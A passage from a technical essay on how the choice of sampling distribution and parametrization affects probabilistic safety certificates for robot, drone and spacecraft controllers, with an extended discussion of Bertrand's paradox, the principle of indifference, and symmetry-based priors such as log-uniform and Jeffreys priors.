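Because the drone may adapt its strategy to the weather of the day, whether a given kind of weather allows a safe flight does not depend on how often it occurs. The failure set is therefore identical in all three cases, and only P changes. Changing P affects the result as a change of parametrization would, by moving probability between weather that the drone can handle and weather that it cannot. Badings and colleagues explicitly state the 90.6% for the uniform distribution, and quoting it without that condition would turn it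 into a claim about real days.

Badings and colleagues use uniform distributions in all their other benchmarks, which come from network protocols and similar systems. They do so because they check their bounds against the results of an earlier method, which computes what share of the parameter region satisfies a specification.

### Policies learned from sampled environments

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, certify one fixed policy for all environments. They treat the distribution P over environments as unknown, and their method needs only a set of environments drawn from it. The policy learns about each one from trial runs, without seeing its parameters. They compare this to taking a drone outside on a new day, when natural conditions determine which environment is sampled.

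Most of the benchmarks use 600 environments, half for learning the policy and half for certifying it. In the drone benchmark, the guarantee is that, with 99% confidence, the policy's probability of reaching its goal falls below 0.71 in at most 2.7% of new environments. The zero-failure formula would give a bound of about 1.5% for 300 environments. The certified bound is looser because the policy's performance in each environment is estimated from trial runs. In a test on 1,000 new environments, the policy fell below 0.71 in 0.3% of them.

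Because the environments are simulated, P had to be chosen, although the algorithm treats it as unknown. Five of the six benchmarks use Beta distributions, which are defined on the interval from 0 to 1. Each of the drone's 15 drift parameters follows a Beta(2, 10) distribution, so it has a mean of one sixth and exceeds one half only 0.6% of the time. A policy that failed exactly when the drift parameter in one particular zone exceeded one half would easily satisfy the 2.7% bound, but it would fail half of the time if that parameter were uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. Tests on the fresh environments cannot reveal this difference because those environments are drawn from the same Beta distributions.

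Schnitzer and colleagues also let the user discard the worst environments from the certification set, so that unlikely outliers don't determine the guarantee. This raises the guaranteed performance, but it also raises the risk bound, to 5.2% when five of the 300 environments are discarded and 7.5% when ten are. But whether an environment is an unlikely outlier depends on P. Conditions that produce five bad environments among 300 under one distribution could produce fifty under another, and a user who discarded only five would still have a low guarantee.

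### Certificates from 2026

*Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (Chi, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) discusses the choice most explicitly. Chi, Turrini and colleagues allow any density over the parameters and note that under a uniform one, every probability in their method is a volume divided by the volume of the whole parameter space. A non-uniform density gives more weight to values that are more likely in operation, which they call the natural meaning in robustness verification. Their experiments nevertheless use a uniform distribution, and they say that nobody measured it in deployment.

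Chi and colleagues ask how many random tests a tester needs to find the violations of several requirements. That number depends on the probability that one draw exposes each violation, so the parametrization affects how many tests are needed as well as the final score. In their ten benchmarks, the lowest certified probability of exposing a violation with one draw is between 25% and 30%.

Most of the parameters in these benchmarks range from 0.33 to 0.66. Suppose a violation occurs in the top quarter of this range. Ten uniform draws miss it 5.6% of the time. If the tester instead draws the parameter's reciprocal uniformly, each draw has only a 14% chance of landing in the top quarter, and ten draws miss the violation 21% of the time. The effect is modest because the range spans only a factor of two. Some of the other parameters are perturbations between −0.25 and 0.25, and testers can't use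 a logarithm or reciprocal for these because the range includes zero.

Kong, Donovan and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Stochastic Control via Covariance Steering with Pick-to-Learn*, define a simulator that includes P. Each run draws an initial state, a set of fixed parameters and random disturbances, and the certificate bounds the probability that a new run violates the specification. In their spacecraft landing example, the uncertain parameter is a factor that scales the strength of gravity.

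Their method designs a controller on a simplified model, runs it in the full simulator, and tightens the design wherever it fails. After 600 runs, the violation probability was at most 4.9% with 99.9% confidence, and the observed rate in 1,000 further runs was 3.1%. The controller designed on the simplified model alone was supposed to violate its constraints at most 5% of the time, but did so in 9.6% of the same 1,000 runs. The certificate accounts for errors in the simplified model, but it doesn't test the assumed distribution of gravity, because the validation runs use the same distribution.

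*Event-Driven Safe Control of a Black-Box Balancing Wheel with Friction-Gated Actuation* (2026) combines a uniform distribution with distributions that have some basis in data. Its test program draws two parameters of each simulated wheel by bootstrapping (resampling recorded data). It draws the mean of a third quantity, described by its logarithm, from the sampling distribution of that mean, and the remaining two parameters uniformly from a box.

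The same study shows that results can depend heavily on where the edges of the box are. When the researchers moved parameters outside it, for example by doubling one or raising another by 40%, the controller designed for robustness violated its safety limits in 6.0% to 12.3% of runs. A version that relied on the learned model without this protection did so in 20.7% to 37.0%. When they changed the structure of the simulated wheel so that its speed responded differently to its control input, both versions failed in at least 99% of runs. Changing the parametrization within the box would not have revealed either problem.

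The following table compares how six of these works chose the distribution for their examples.

| Work | What the program draws | Distribution | Reason given or implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campi and colleagues | Two auxiliary coordinates of a plant | Uniform | None |
| Akella and colleagues | Starting positions and goals of robots | Uniform | The result bounds a volume |
| Badings and colleagues | Weather conditions; parameters of protocols | Uniform, and two skewed winds | Comparison with an earlier method, for the protocols |
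| Liu and colleagues | Transition probabilities | Uniform unless otherwise specified | None with the assumption |
| Schnitzer and colleagues | Parameters of transition probabilities | Beta in five benchmarks, uniform in one | None with the list of distributions |
| Chi and colleagues | Parameters of transition probabilities | Uniform | None, but labeled as not measured |

In two of the six cases, the way the result is used gives a reason to choose a uniform distribution. One result measures a volume, and the other is compared with an earlier method. Neither reason favors a particular parametrization, because a volume depends on the coordinates and the comparison uses whatever coordinates the earlier method used.

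The researchers can reasonably defend their choice of P in a paper about a method, because their examples test whether a bound holds and how tight it is. Any P will do for that purpose, as long as the test cases come from the same P, and an engineer with a real system is supposed to substitute a better one. The defense fails once somebody presents the resulting percentage as a property of the controller, and a phrase such as "all plants in the uncertainty set" except 1% invites that reading.

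### Ranges in training

Training involves the same choice, although no theorem requires anyone to state it. Uniform draws are common in the set-ups described so far. *TRANSIC* draws its joint-stiffness factors log-uniformly, but from a range too narrow for the choice to matter.

Engineers often write a range as a multiple of the default value, but sampling the multiplier uniformly is equivalent to sampling the parameter itself uniformly. For example, multiplying a default mass of 2 kg by a factor drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5 gives a mass that is uniform between 1 and 3 kg, and so does adding an offset drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 kg. Treating equal ratios equally would require a different distribution for the factor, such as a log-uniform one.

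The endpoints can reveal more about what an engineer had in mind. A range from 0.5 to 1.5 times the default is symmetric around the default in absolute terms. Peng and colleagues varied the masses of a robot arm's links from 0.25 to 4 times the default, which is symmetric in ratios because a link can be four times lighter or four times heavier. Whoever chooses such a range seems to regard these two errors as equally plausible.

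A uniform draw would break that symmetry. It would make a link heavier than its default 80% of the time, with an average of 2.1 times the default mass, whereas a log-uniform draw would make it heavier half the time. Joint damping in the same project ranges from 0.2 to 20 times the default. A uniform draw over that range would exceed the default 96% of the time and average about ten times the default, whereas a log-uniform draw would exceed it 65% of the time.

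A controller trained on the uniform version would get little practice with light links and weakly damped joints, even though the range includes them. Whether this makes the controller worse depends on the real robot. If its joints have less friction than the engineer expected, most of the training uses friction values above the default, when the real value is below it. An engineer can check for this imbalance before training with one line of arithmetic, by computing the fraction of draws that fall below the default. Methods that adjust the distribution during training, for example by maximizing its entropy, still require a choice of parametrization.

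### Two formats for the same contact

A simulator's input format can also determine the parametrization without anyone deliberately choosing it. In the physics simulator MuJoCo, users can specify the softness of a contact between two bodies as either a time constant and a damping ratio or a stiffness and a damping constant. Both pairs describe how quickly the contact pushes overlapping bodies apart and how much they bounce. An engineer who randomizes the numbers in the input file will naturally sample uniformly over whichever pair is there.

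The two formats are related in the same way as the spring's coordinates in the earlier example. For a unit mass on a spring with a damper, the time constant is τ = 1/(ζω), where ζ is the damping ratio and ω the natural frequency. The stiffness is k = 1/(τζ)² and the damping constant is c = 2/τ.

With a damping ratio of 1, time constants from 0.01 to 0.04 seconds correspond to stiffnesses from 10,000 down to 625 in matching units. Suppose a gripper loses its hold on any contact with a stiffness below 2,500, which corresponds to a time constant above 0.02 seconds. V is then 67% if the program draws the time constant uniformly, but 20% if it draws the stiffness uniformly.

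The gap widens if the program randomizes both numbers of a pair. The Jacobian determinant of the change from time constant τ and damping ratio ζ to stiffness and damping is 4/(τ⁴ζ³). For a given damping ratio, a distribution that is uniform over stiffness and damping therefore has 256 times as much density at a time constant of 0.01 seconds as at 0.04 seconds, if its region includes both points.

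## Why does the principle of indifference fail for continuous quantities?

An engineer who draws a mass uniformly because nobody knows its distribution is applying the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities one has no reason to tell apart. Gottfried Leibniz stated a version of it in 1678 and believed that metaphysics could prove it, according to *Indifference* (van Fraassen, 1989), a book chapter on symmetry in probability theory. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the principle its present name in 1921.

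The principle of indifference is hard to doubt for dice. Exactly one of six faces will land on top, and someone who knows of no difference between the faces has no reason to expect a six more than a one. Shackel (2024), in *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox*, calls the principle a necessary truth. He argues that if you have the same reason to expect each card in a shuffled pack, it makes no sense to give the king of hearts a different probability from the ace of spades.

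Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that a die is a carefully made cube and that players roll it vigorously. The cube's symmetry and the vigorous roll explain why the faces come up equally often, which ignorance alone would not explain. Unlike a range of masses, a die also comes already divided into six cases.

Scientists nevertheless applied the principle to continuous quantities early on. In the 1730s, as van Fraassen recounts, Daniel Bernoulli used it to argue that the layout of the solar system could not be due to chance. The orbits of the six known planets were all tilted by at most 7.5 degrees from the sun's equator, out of a possible 90. Bernoulli treated the tilt as uniform and the planets as independent, so the probability that all six tilts would be this small was (1/12)⁶, or about 3 in 10 million. But a tilt can also be described by the direction of the axis at right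 angles to the orbit. If that direction is uniform over the sphere, the probability of such a small tilt is 1 − cos 7.5° = 0.86% for each orbit, and about 4 in 10 trillion for all six. Both results support Bernoulli's conclusion, but they differ by a factor of more than 800,000.

### Bertrand's chords

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand attacked this use of the principle in an 1889 textbook. Futility Closet's *Bertrand's Paradox* (2017) translates his simplest example. If a number is chosen at random between 0 and 100, the probability that it is greater than 50 seems to be 1/2. Its square lies between 0 and 10,000, so the probability that the square is greater than 2,500 seems to be 3/4. Yet the number is greater than 50 exactly when its square is greater than 2,500.

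Bertrand's most famous example concerns a chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle. He asked how likely a random chord is to be longer than the sides of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle, and he answered in three ways.

- Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and choose the other end uniformly on the circumference. The corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if it ends on the arc opposite the fixed corner. The probability is 1/3.
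- Fix the direction of the chord, and choose the point where it crosses the radius at right angles to it. Each side of the triangle lies halfway between the center and the circumference, so the chord is longer if it crosses the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
- Choose the midpoint of the chord uniformly over the area of the circle. The chord is longer if its midpoint lies in a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

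These procedures are three parametrizations of one number. A chord's length depends only on its distance d from the center, and the chord is longer than a side when d is less than half the radius r. Choosing a point uniformly along the radius makes d uniform, and choosing the chord's midpoint uniformly by area makes d² uniform. Choosing an endpoint uniformly on the circle makes the angle between the chord and the circle's tangent uniform. An engineer might similarly sample the friction angle uniformly instead of the friction coefficient.

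There are more possibilities than these three. If (d/r)ᵏ is uniform, the probability is (1/2)ᵏ, and a suitable positive k gives any answer between 0 and 1. *The Principles of Probability* (Swanson, 2025) states the principle of indifference rigorously within a formal logic, and that version is also consistent with any answer from 0 to 1.

### Boxes, wine and water

Van Fraassen's example uses iron cubes instead of chords. A factory makes the cubes with edges of at most 2 cm. The probability that a cube's edge is at most 1 cm is 1/2 if the edge length is uniformly distributed, 1/4 if the area of a face is, and 1/8 if the volume is.

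The factory example also applies to simulators. Suppose a robot handles wooden cubes with a density of 500 kg per cubic meter and edges of up to 20 cm, so the heaviest weighs 4 kg. The gripper fails on cubes with edges of 10 cm or less, which weigh at most 0.5 kg. The gripper's violation probability is 50% if the program draws the edge length uniformly and 12.5% if it draws the mass uniformly. Simulators need both the edge length and the mass, and an engineer may randomize whichever comes first in the input file.

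Because this range starts at zero, the disagreement can be much worse than it was for the arm that lifts 0.5 to 8 kg. If the gripper failed only on cubes lighter than 40 grams, a uniform draw over mass would give V = 1%. Those cubes have edges of up to 4.3 cm, so a uniform draw over edge length would give V = 21.5%. Even if V were at most 0.1% in mass, it could still be 10% in edge length. The density ratio grows without limit near zero, so no constant C can convert a bound in mass into a bound in edge length.

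A third example, which van Fraassen credits to the mathematician Richard von Mises, concerns a mixture of wine and water. In a common version, the ratio of wine to water is between 1/3 and 3, and we want the probability that it is at most 2. If this ratio is uniformly distributed, the probability is (2 − 1/3)/(3 − 1/3) = 5/8. The same event can be described as the ratio of water to wine being at least 1/2. If that ratio is uniformly distributed over its range, which is also 1/3 to 3, the probability is (3 − 1/2)/(3 − 1/3) = 15/16. The two ratios have the same range and differ only in which liquid comes first, so it is hard to call either one the natural choice.

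Engineers use such ratios to describe how a wheeled robot's weight is divided between its axles. Suppose the front axle carries between one third and three times the rear axle's load, and the robot steers badly when the front axle carries more than twice the rear axle's load. V is 37.5% if the program draws the front-to-rear ratio uniformly, 6.25% if it draws the rear-to-front ratio uniformly, and 16.7% if it draws the front axle's share of the total weight uniformly between 25% and 75%.

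### Three premises that cannot all be true

The examples share one argument, which can be stated for the arm and its range of 0.5 to 8 kg.

1. Someone who knows only the range of a mass is just as ignorant about its logarithm and its reciprocal, because each of these numbers determines the others.
2. Someone who is ignorant about a quantity in this way should give it a uniform distribution.
3. An event has only one probability.

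The probability of a mass below 1 kg is then 6.7%, 25% and 53.3% at once, which is a contradiction. One can relax the premise that probabilities are single-valued by representing ignorance with a set of distributions, as in imprecise probability. Most of the replies below instead reject or restrict one of the other two premises.

### Does ignorance call for a uniform distribution?

Keynes knew the problem from Johannes von Kries's example of the volume and density of a fixed mass of liquid. The two are reciprocals, like m and 1/m. Keynes calls them "alternative methods of measuring the same objective quantity" in a passage quoted by the blog post *Appendix A. Keynes finds an incongruity*. His remedy was to restrict the principle to indivisible alternatives, which cannot be split into further alternatives of the same kind. The faces of a die qualify, but an interval of masses does not, because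 "between 1 and 2 kg" splits into "between 1 and 1.5 kg" and "between 1.5 and 2 kg", and so on without end.

This avoids the contradiction but leaves the engineer without a uniform distribution. Keynes tried to recover one by dividing a line into a finite number of equal segments, applying the principle to the segments, and then making them shorter. But segments of equal length in mass are unequal in log-mass, so the answer depends on whether the line represents mass or log-mass.

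A computer can store only finitely many numbers, but if each is equally probable, V still depends on the storage format. The usual floating-point format has as many numbers between 0.5 and 1 as between 4 and 8. If every storable mass from 0.5 to 8 kg is equally probable, the arm that flings away objects below 1 kg has a V of 25%. If the program stores masses in whole grams, V is 6.7%.

*Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that Bertrand's paradox also matters for finite lists of outcomes, because the listed outcomes may not be the right ones to treat as equally likely. Someone who applies the principle would give metal a probability of 1/2 if told that an object is either metal or wood, but 2/3 if told that it is steel, aluminium or wood. Keynes could object to the first list because metal can be divided into kinds, but the same objection applies to the second list because steel can be divided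 too.

Van Fraassen rejects the principle altogether as a source of probabilities. Most commentators had said that Bertrand's problems are not well posed until someone specifies which parameter is uniform. Van Fraassen answers that requiring this specification already gives up the principle, which was meant to supply it. He also argues that even an unambiguous principle could not guarantee that its probabilities match frequencies in the world.

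In his discussion of Buffon's needle, the principle seems to predict a frequency without any data, but the prediction depends on which variable is taken to be uniform. A needle falls on a floor with parallel lines two needle lengths apart. If its angle to the lines and its distance from the nearest line are uniform and independent, it crosses a line with probability 1/π, or 31.8%, which agrees well with experiments. The needle's direction can also be described by how far its tip reaches toward the line, which, measured in needle lengths, is the sine of its angle. If this reach is uniform instead of the angle, the probability is 25%.

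On van Fraassen's view, a uniform sampling distribution is an assumption that needs evidence like any other. One can object that a tester without data still has to choose some distribution, and van Fraassen accepts this. He writes that choosing a model is a risk, and that the only way to eliminate the risk is to stop theorizing.

Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, keeps the principle of indifference but denies that a probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. On his account, someone who is completely ignorant has the same degree of belief in every outcome that is neither certain nor impossible, even when one outcome is part of another. Such a person would believe "below 1 kg" as strongly as "below 4 kg". Changing the parametrization causes no contradiction, because the degree of belief doesn't depend on the length of the interval.

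A scenario certificate needs a probability distribution P to sample from, and Norton's degrees of belief can't supply one because they don't add up the way probabilities do. A tester who agrees with him can still choose P to express how much each mass matters, but cannot present it as a description of ignorance.

### Is the question at fault?

Others reply that the fault lies in Bertrand's question. Louis Marinoff argued in 1994 that it combines several questions, each of which has a definite answer once we specify how the chord is produced. A tester who took this view would not speak of a "random mass" without naming the procedure that generates it. The tester would also have to state the distribution behind every published percentage, as Badings and colleagues did for their 90.6% of good drone days.

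Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, objects that a question can be ill-posed either because it is ambiguous or because it is definite but has no unique answer. Only the second is a failure of the principle, since the principle still gives an answer to each clearer version of an ambiguous question. Shackel thinks the chord question is of the second kind, because Bertrand asked about random choice in general, and not knowing the method of choice is just more of the ignorance that the principle was meant to handle.

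He also sees a reason to exclude the midpoint procedure, because it gives probability zero to the set of all diameters. This is not convincing, because the other two procedures do the same. A uniformly chosen point on the radius has probability zero of being the center, and a uniformly chosen endpoint has probability zero of being exactly opposite the other end. Even if the midpoint procedure were excluded, 1/3 and 1/2 would remain. Jaynes (1973) claimed that symmetry leaves only 1/2, but Shackel replies that Jaynes solved the special case of straws thrown onto a circle.

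Not knowing which method to use is also a kind of ignorance, but being indifferent between the methods does not solve the problem, because the result depends on which methods are listed. For the arm, averaging the results for mass, log-mass and 1/m gives V = 28.3%. Adding the square root of mass, which gives 13.8%, lowers the average to 24.7%, and there is no rule for where the list should end. Shackel makes the same point about the set of all distributions. Equal weight can be spread over that set in infinitely many ways, these give contradictory results, and being indifferent between them starts a regress.

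The 2024 book *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* proposes a more general epistemic principle that limits where indifference applies. This would preserve the principle of indifference for dice and cards, but it would not give an engineer a distribution for a simulator parameter such as mass.

The newest reply disputes the regress. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2014) proposed averaging over all the ways of producing a chord, and *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) defends a revised version against Shackel. Suppose the range is cut into n cells of equal length, and a distribution is picked at random by any method that treats the cells alike, so that swapping two cells makes no difference. Every cell then has the same average probability, which is 1/n because the averages add up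 to 1. The average distribution is therefore uniform whichever method is used, and no further rule is needed to choose between the methods.

The argument depends on what "equal length" means. The arm's average V is 6.7% with cells of equal length in mass, and 25% with cells of equal length in log-mass. Sassoli de Bianchi concedes the point and proves that no probability distribution stays the same under both rearranging equal cells and stretching or squeezing parts of the range. Rearranging forces the distribution to be uniform, so the lower half of the range has probability 1/2. Squeezing that half into the lowest quarter, and stretching the rest to fill the gap, gives the lowest quarter probability 1/2, but under a uniform distribution it should have 1/4. Averaging over distributions therefore cannot determine which intervals count as equal.

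Sassoli de Bianchi holds that this information has to come from a physical model of what is being randomized. A stick thrown across the circle gives 1/2, two pebbles tossed onto the circumference give 1/3, and one pebble tossed inside it gives 1/4. An engineer can follow this advice when a known process produces the unknown quantity. For example, if a worker saws cubes from a bar and the cut length varies, edge length is a sensible parameter to start with. The advice is less useful for the unknown mass of a particular robot arm, because no known random process produced that mass.

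### Are we equally ignorant about mass and log-mass?

The philosopher Roger White has defended the principle by arguing that people misjudge when their evidence is symmetric. His argument can be applied to the wooden cubes, whose edges measure up to 2 decimeters and whose faces therefore measure up to 4 square decimeters. Suppose someone thinks the evidence is symmetric between an edge below 1 and an edge above 1, and also among the face areas 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. An edge below 1 means a face area below 1, so the evidence would be symmetric between the areas 0–1 and 1–4, as well as between 0–1 and 1–2. If symmetry carries over from one pair to the next, the evidence would also be symmetric between 1–2 and 1–4.

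But that is absurd, because 1–4 includes 1–2 and two other live possibilities. The absurdity arises without any mention of probabilities, so White concludes that the principle is not at fault and that at least one of the judgments of symmetry was wrong.

White's argument is weakest in assuming that symmetry carries over from one comparison to the next. Evidence sometimes favors neither of two claims because it gives no way to compare them. If such pairs count as symmetric, symmetry can fail to carry over, and White's argument no longer defends the principle. If they do not count, the principle applies only where the evidence is balanced, and White's argument does not identify which of the conflicting judgments to drop. An engineer would need a positive reason to treat equal intervals of mass, rather than equal ratios, as equally supported, and not knowing the distribution is not such a reason.

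Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, accept that the principle yields uniform distributions but deny that relabeling has to preserve them. They use the Haar measure, which generalizes the uniform distribution, and treat Bertrand's paradox as a proof that a one-to-one relabeling can make a uniform distribution non-uniform. They don't think this threatens the principle, because relabeling does not change the probability of any event. For example, the arm's V stays at 6.7% when a tester correctly converts a uniform distribution over mass to log-mass.

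This makes each tester consistent, but it doesn't determine which label to start from. A colleague who starts with log-mass can be just as careful and report 25%. Gyenis and Rédei argue that no version of the principle can ensure that its probabilities are accurate or predict successfully, so the two testers would have to weigh some objects to learn whether either number is close to how often the arm will fail.

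## Can symmetry, information or entropy single out one parametrization?

An engineer choosing between mass and log-mass needs a reason other than ignorance, and the best-known proposal uses symmetry. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, agreed that intuition is a poor guide to which events are equally likely. He proposed comparing whole problems instead, and assigning the same probabilities in two problems when we have the same information in both.

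On this view, the answer to a question should not depend on anything the question leaves unspecified. Bertrand's question about a random chord doesn't specify the observer's line of sight or the circle's size or position, so the distribution of chords should not depend on them. Jaynes imagined long straws falling onto a circle on the floor and applied these requirements one at a time.

- **Rotation:** The density of the chords' midpoints can depend only on their distance r from the center.
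- **Scale:** A straw that crosses a small circle inside a larger one makes a chord in both. If the midpoints follow the same pattern in both circles, their density per unit of area must be proportional to r^(q−2) for some positive number q. The chord is then longer than the triangle's side with probability (1/2)^q. This rules out choosing endpoints uniformly on the circumference, but it still allows 1/2 (q = 1) and 1/4 (q = 2).
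- **Translation:** If the circle moves a little, each straw's distance from the center changes by an amount that depends on the straw's direction. Only a uniform distribution of distances survives all such moves, so q = 1 and the probability is 1/2.

Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the lengths of 128 chords agreed closely with this distribution. Any other distribution would have to differ between circles in slightly different positions, and nobody tossing straws while standing has enough control to produce such a difference.

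*Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) showed that the same three symmetries also lead to Bertrand's other two answers. One of them, 1/4, results if the experimenter throws a dart with a straw attached, then turns the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of the chord. Moving the circle then changes the chord but not its midpoint, whereas a tossed straw stays on the same line and its chord gets a new midpoint. Translation invariance therefore requires the midpoint to be equally likely to land in equal areas of the circle, which gives 1/4.

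To get 1/3, Drory balanced a pointed stick on a random point of the circumference and let it fall. The stick fell across the circle in 363 of 700 attempts, and 123 of the resulting chords (33.9%) were longer than the triangle's side. The procedure determines what "moving the circle" means mathematically, so Drory concludes that symmetry can be used to help calculate the distribution for a given procedure, but not to choose the procedure.

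### What a change of units requires

Simulator parameters such as mass have a symmetry of their own, because nothing physical depends on whether an engineer uses kilograms or pounds. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, derived a distribution from this kind of symmetry for two observers whose watches run at different speeds. The same argument works for mass. Let f be the density that one engineer assigns to a mass m in kilograms, and g the density that another assigns to the same mass in pounds, c·m with c ≈ 2.2. If they agree about every event, the rule for densities gives f(m) = c·g(cm). If both are equally ignorant of the scale, f and g must be the same function, so

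f(m) = c·f(cm) for every c.

Setting m = 1 gives f(c) = f(1)/c. The density is therefore proportional to 1/m, which is the log-uniform form.

However, this derivation assumes that the engineers know no limits on the mass. Over all positive masses, 1/m has an infinite integral, so it isn't a probability distribution. An engineer who tests an arm from 0.5 to 8 kg has limits, which become about 1.1 and 17.6 pounds when the units change. A uniform distribution between the limits in kilograms is also uniform between the limits in pounds, so engineers using either unit assign the same probability to every event. The uniform distribution therefore passes the test, as does any other distribution whose shape depends only on the ratio of the mass to the limits.

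Jaynes conceded that when m has real limits, the changes of scale do not strictly form a group, the mathematical structure his method relies on, but he maintained that the density must still have the form 1/m within those limits. That is reasonable if the limits are so remote that they hardly matter, but it is less convincing for a test program, where the engineer chooses both limits and every draw depends on them.

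Two more requirements would single out the log-uniform distribution. The first is that narrowing the range should only cut off part of the old distribution and rescale the rest. The ratio of the densities at two masses then cannot depend on the limits. Since it cannot depend on the units either, the density must be proportional to m^k, with the same k for every range. k is 0 for uniform sampling over mass, −1 for log-uniform sampling, and −2 for uniform sampling over 1/m. The arm that flings away objects below 1 kg can still have any V between 0 and 1, depending on k.

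The second requirement is that applying the same rule to 1/m should give the same probabilities. If m has a density proportional to m^k, then u = 1/m has a density proportional to u^(−k−2). The exponents are equal only if k = −1. Requiring the same for squares, cubes or any other power of m also gives k = −1.

### When the log-uniform distribution helps

The best argument for log-uniform sampling is that an engineer who sees no reason to prefer mass to its reciprocal, or the edge of a cube to its volume, can draw any of them log-uniformly and get the same V. Jaynes credits a version of this argument to the statistician Harold Jeffreys. For wooden cubes with edges from 5 to 20 cm, a gripper that fails at 10 cm or less has V = 50% whether the program draws the edge length or the mass log-uniformly. The robot that steers badly when its front axle carries more than twice the rear axle's load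 has V = 18.5% whether the program draws the front-to-rear or the rear-to-front load ratio log-uniformly.

The agreement does not extend to all changes of parameter, as Jaynes points out. It does not hold for the friction coefficient and the friction angle, which are not powers of each other. For the wheeled robot that fails when μ is below 0.4, V is 38.7% if the program draws the coefficient log-uniformly and 44.0% if it draws the angle log-uniformly. This gap is narrower than the one between 20% and 60% under uniform sampling. The argument from units does not help either, because a friction coefficient has the same value in every system of units.

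Adding a constant to a parameter can also change V. Suppose the arm's gripper weighs 2 kg, and the engineer describes the load by the combined mass of gripper and object, from 2.5 to 10 kg. The arm now fails below 3 kg, and V is still 6.7% for a uniform draw but falls from 25% to 13.2% for a log-uniform one. A uniform distribution stays uniform when the zero point shifts, and a log-uniform distribution stays log-uniform under powers and reciprocals. Choosing between them requires knowing which of these changes leaves the problem the same. For example, a position along a track has an arbitrary zero, which favors a uniform distribution, but a mass of zero has a physical meaning.

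A log-uniform distribution also needs a lower limit above zero, and V can depend heavily on where the engineer sets it. For the gripper that fails on cubes with edges of 10 cm or less, lowering the limit from 5 cm to 1 cm raises V from 50% to 76.9%, and lowering it to 1 mm raises V to 86.9%. With uniform sampling of the edge length, V is 33.3%, 47.4% and 49.7% for the same three limits. An engineer who doesn't know the smallest object a robot will handle gains little from switching to log-uniform sampling, because V then depends largely on a guess about the limit.

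### Random orientations

Symmetry works much better for orientations. For example, a robot that has to catch a tumbling satellite might fail if the satellite's antenna points within 10 degrees of the robot's camera. A program could describe the antenna's direction by two angles, as on a globe with the camera at the north pole. The polar angle runs from 0 to 180 degrees, and drawing it uniformly gives V = 10/180 = 5.6%.

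The engineer could equally have placed the camera on the equator of this globe. Drawing both angles uniformly would then give a V of only about 0.5% for the same robot and the same failures, because uniform angles concentrate samples near the poles. If no direction in space is special, turning the globe should not change any probability, so equal areas on the sphere must have equal probability. The share of the sphere within 10 degrees of any direction is (1 − cos 10°)/2, so V = 0.76% wherever the pole is. A program can produce this distribution by drawing the cosine of the polar angle uniformly between −1 and 1, and the other angle uniformly between 0 and 360 degrees.

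The symmetry argument works for a sphere because the sphere has no edges that move with the coordinates and its total area is finite. Uniform and log-uniform distributions over a mass range both keep their form when the units change, but on the sphere only the distribution that gives equal areas equal probability is unchanged by every rotation.

The symmetry has to exist in the world, though. A satellite may tumble freely, but gravity usually makes a mug on a table stand upright or lie on its side. Drawing the mug's orientation uniformly would mostly produce mugs at impossible angles. Rotation about the vertical axis is still a symmetry, so an engineer may have good reason to draw the mug's heading uniformly. Choosing a distribution for its tilt requires evidence about how people put down mugs.

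### The shape of a rigid body

A rigid body has ten inertial parameters, which are its mass, three numbers for its center of mass and six for how the mass is spread out. In robotics, *identification* means estimating these numbers from recorded motion. According to *Identification of Fully Physical Consistent Inertial Parameters using Optimization on Manifolds* (2016), the classical methods treat the ten numbers as a point in ordinary ten-dimensional space and can return values that no physical body could have. The paper gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a body with given values to exist. It then uses this condition in an identification method and tests the method on the arm of the humanoid robot iCub.

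Random sampling can also produce physically impossible bodies. A body's moments of inertia measure how hard it is to spin about each of its three axes, and none of them can exceed the sum of the other two. For a cube, whose three moments are equal, sampling each moment independently and uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5 times its nominal value violates this limit in 6.25% of draws.

One can avoid this by placing the ten numbers in a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix J, which contains the mass, the mass times each coordinate of its center, and the averages of products such as x² and xy weighted by mass. Any body with some thickness in every direction makes J positive definite, the matrix counterpart of a positive number. A small change dJ then has a natural length,

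ds² = tr((J⁻¹ dJ)²),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Moving the origin, turning the axes or changing the units replaces J with AJAᵀ for some matrix A, or multiplies it by a constant, and ds stays the same. If only a single positive number m is unknown, the formula reduces to ds = dm/m, so equal lengths are equal ratios. Equal volumes in this geometry therefore extend log-uniform sampling to all ten parameters.

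But a uniform density over the ten entries of J also stays uniform when the axes are moved or turned, because the entries change linearly. As with units of mass, the symmetry allows both distributions. The geometry is a good reason to avoid impossible bodies and to measure differences independently of the axes, but it doesn't determine how likely each body is.

Physics can also supply a scale for comparing errors. Yang and Hatton (2026), in *Coordinate-Independent Robot Model Identification*, point out that the usual least-squares fit of a robot model depends on the coordinates, units and scaling used to express forces. They remove this dependence by weighting the errors with a metric derived from the mechanical system. The fits became more accurate for a small drone with a pendulum and for a drag-dominated robot. The metric measures how much a given force error matters, but an engineer who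 wants to sample a mass still has to decide which differences in mass matter equally.

### Information depends on the measurement

Jeffreys proposed a general rule that uses a measurement to decide which differences count as equal. Suppose a measurement x has probability density p(x|θ) when the parameter is θ. The Fisher information,

I(θ) = E[(∂ ln p(x|θ)/∂θ)²],

is large where a small change in θ has a clear effect on the measurements. The Jeffreys prior is the distribution with density proportional to √I(θ). (A prior is a distribution that represents what someone believes before seeing data.) It therefore gives more probability to parts of the range where the measurement separates nearby values well.

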